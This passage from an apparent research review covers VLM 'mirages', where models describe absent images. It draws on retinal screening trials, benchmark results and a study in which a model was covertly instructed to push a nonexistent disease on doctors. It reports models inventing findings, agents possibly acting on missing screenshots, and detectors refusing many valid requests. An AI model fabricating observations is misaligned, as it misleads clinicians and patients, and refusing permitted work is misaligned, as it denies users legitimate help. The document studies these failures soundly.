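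Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States for the system's pivotal trial, published in 2018. The system produced a result for 819 of the 852 participants who had complete reference photographs (96.1%). Among those 819, it detected 87% of the cases of more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the people without it.

The 96% rate reflects repeated attempts, so it is a poor measure of how often the first photograph was good enough. When the system rejected a photograph, the operator took another. If that kept failing, staff dilated the patient's pupils with drops and tried again. Roughly a quarter of participants needed the drops, which blur vision for several hours.

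Google's retinal system had more trouble in ordinary clinics. Beede and colleagues studied its use at 11 clinics in Thailand and reported in 2020 that it had rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) in the first six months. This figure is not directly comparable with the IDx-DR figure, because it counts images rather than people after retakes. Conditions also differed, as nurses in Thailand often worked in rooms they could not darken and usually took the photographs without dilating the pupils.

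When the system rejected a photograph as ungradable, the study's rules sent the patient to a specialist elsewhere. This could mean another journey and another day off work, even for patients with healthy eyes. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs they felt able to read themselves, and some discouraged patients from taking part. The researchers later changed the procedure so that an eye specialist looked at rejected photographs before anyone referred the patient.

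The system was accurate when it gave a result. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai primary care sites and in 2022 reported an accuracy of about 95% for sight-threatening disease. The sites still referred almost a third of patients, for suspected disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight.

VLM detectors would place a similar or greater burden on a clinic. The Qwen model that Ahmed and colleagues trained refused 14.8% of valid requests on average, and the ensembles that Miah and colleagues built refused between 19% and 37%. By contrast, the 21% of photographs rejected in the Thai clinics included many that really were poor. A retinal clinic can retake a photograph while the patient is still there, but a radiology system may reject an X-ray hours after the patient has gone home.

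These studies provide much more evidence about the consequences of declining than about detecting mirages. A quality check on a retinal photograph tests for blur, darkness and missing parts, but it would accept a sharp photograph of another patient's eye.

### Whether doctors catch invented findings

Escalation assumes that a human reviewer will notice when an answer is wrong. Le Guellec and colleagues at Lille University Hospital tested a similar assumption in *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*. 山下 (2026) reports in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*, an article for the Japanese news site ITmedia, that 41 doctors diagnosed brain MRI scans with help from a language model. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to suggest "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease that doesn't exist, as the most likely diagnosis.

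Eighteen of the 41 doctors (44%) added the invented disease to their own list of possible diagnoses. All 18 were among the 26 doctors with six months or less of training in neuroradiology, so 69% of that group added it. None of the 15 doctors with more training did, but with a group that small, the true rate among more experienced doctors could still be about 18%.

The harm was smaller than you might expect from the headline figure. Fifteen of the 18 kept the correct diagnosis in first place and put the invented one second or third. Their median confidence was 37% in the invented diagnosis and 80% in their first choice. The model's help also raised overall diagnostic accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the invented disease gained as much as those who rejected it. In practice, an extra diagnosis on the list could still lead to unnecessary tests.

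The people who gain most from such help may be the least able to check it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a related experiment by Schramm and colleagues with 12 readers of brain MRI scans, ranging from neurology and neurosurgery residents to board-certified neuroradiologists. The language model's answers were more accurate when experienced readers described the scan to it, but its help improved those readers' accuracy less. A hospital that gives the tool to its least experienced staff would therefore be relying on them for both weaker descriptions of the scans and weaker checks of the model's answers.

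The Lille test was easier than catching a mirage because the doctors had the scan in front of them and could have looked up the disease and found nothing. The diagnoses Gemini 3 Pro invented were mostly of real, serious diseases. A report of an acute infarction would look ordinary even if the scan had never reached the model, and knowing which diseases exist would not help a doctor catch the error. Experience may also protect doctors less when the suggestion is plausible, since automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, affects experienced radiologists too.

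A reviewer therefore needs to open the original image from the hospital's archive, not from the model's input. If the system shows the doctor the wrong X-ray it gave the model, the doctor may agree with an accurate description of the wrong patient. If the system shows only the model's text, the doctor has no image to check it against. The Lille study tested neither arrangement, so it supports using trained reviewers, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many mirages they would catch.

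No published trial seems to have tested an abstaining VLM in patient care, not even MARCUS, the heart-test system with a reported mirage rate of zero. Basic clinical questions are still open, such as how many scans would need repeating and whether doctors would start to ignore the refusals.

### Documents, agents and vehicles

There is even less evidence outside medicine, but both large benchmarks include scanned documents. The table compares results for these documents and for medical questions, averaged across the five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested with and without images. It leaves out the domains whose figures appear earlier.

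| Questions | Correct without the image | Correct with the image | Noted that the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% | 49% |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 34% | 88% | 23% |
| Radiology | 31% | 67% | 36% |
| Pathology (PathVQA) | 28% | 46% | 37% |
| Medical exams (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images, which lowers the last column and means its accuracy is based on a small sample. The differences between domains are still large. Models could rarely guess the text in a photograph they hadn't been given, but they scored almost the same on the medical exam questions with or without the image.

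An invented invoice total is therefore more likely to be wrong than an invented exam answer, and easier to catch. A company can compare the total with the purchase order or check that the items add up to it. Infographics are less safe, since models answered a third of those questions correctly from general knowledge. Even for photographed text, the models noted the missing image only about half the time, so a pipeline that relied on them to report failed uploads would miss many.

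For agents that operate software, the relevant test would withhold a screenshot or supply an outdated one, then record what the agent does next. An agent that can't see a button may produce a mirage by describing it, or may click where the button used to be and delete a file or send a payment. The benchmarks by Miah and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues score only answers to questions. No published test seems to measure how often agents act as if they had received a missing screenshot, or whether any of the detectors would stop them.

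Javadov and colleagues came closest to a test for vehicles, with driving questions that withheld three of six camera views. But the model always received some views, and it didn't control a vehicle. A car on a motorway can't decline to answer and wait for its camera to recover, as a parked car could. It needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down or relying on other sensors, and none of the abstention methods for VLMs provides one.
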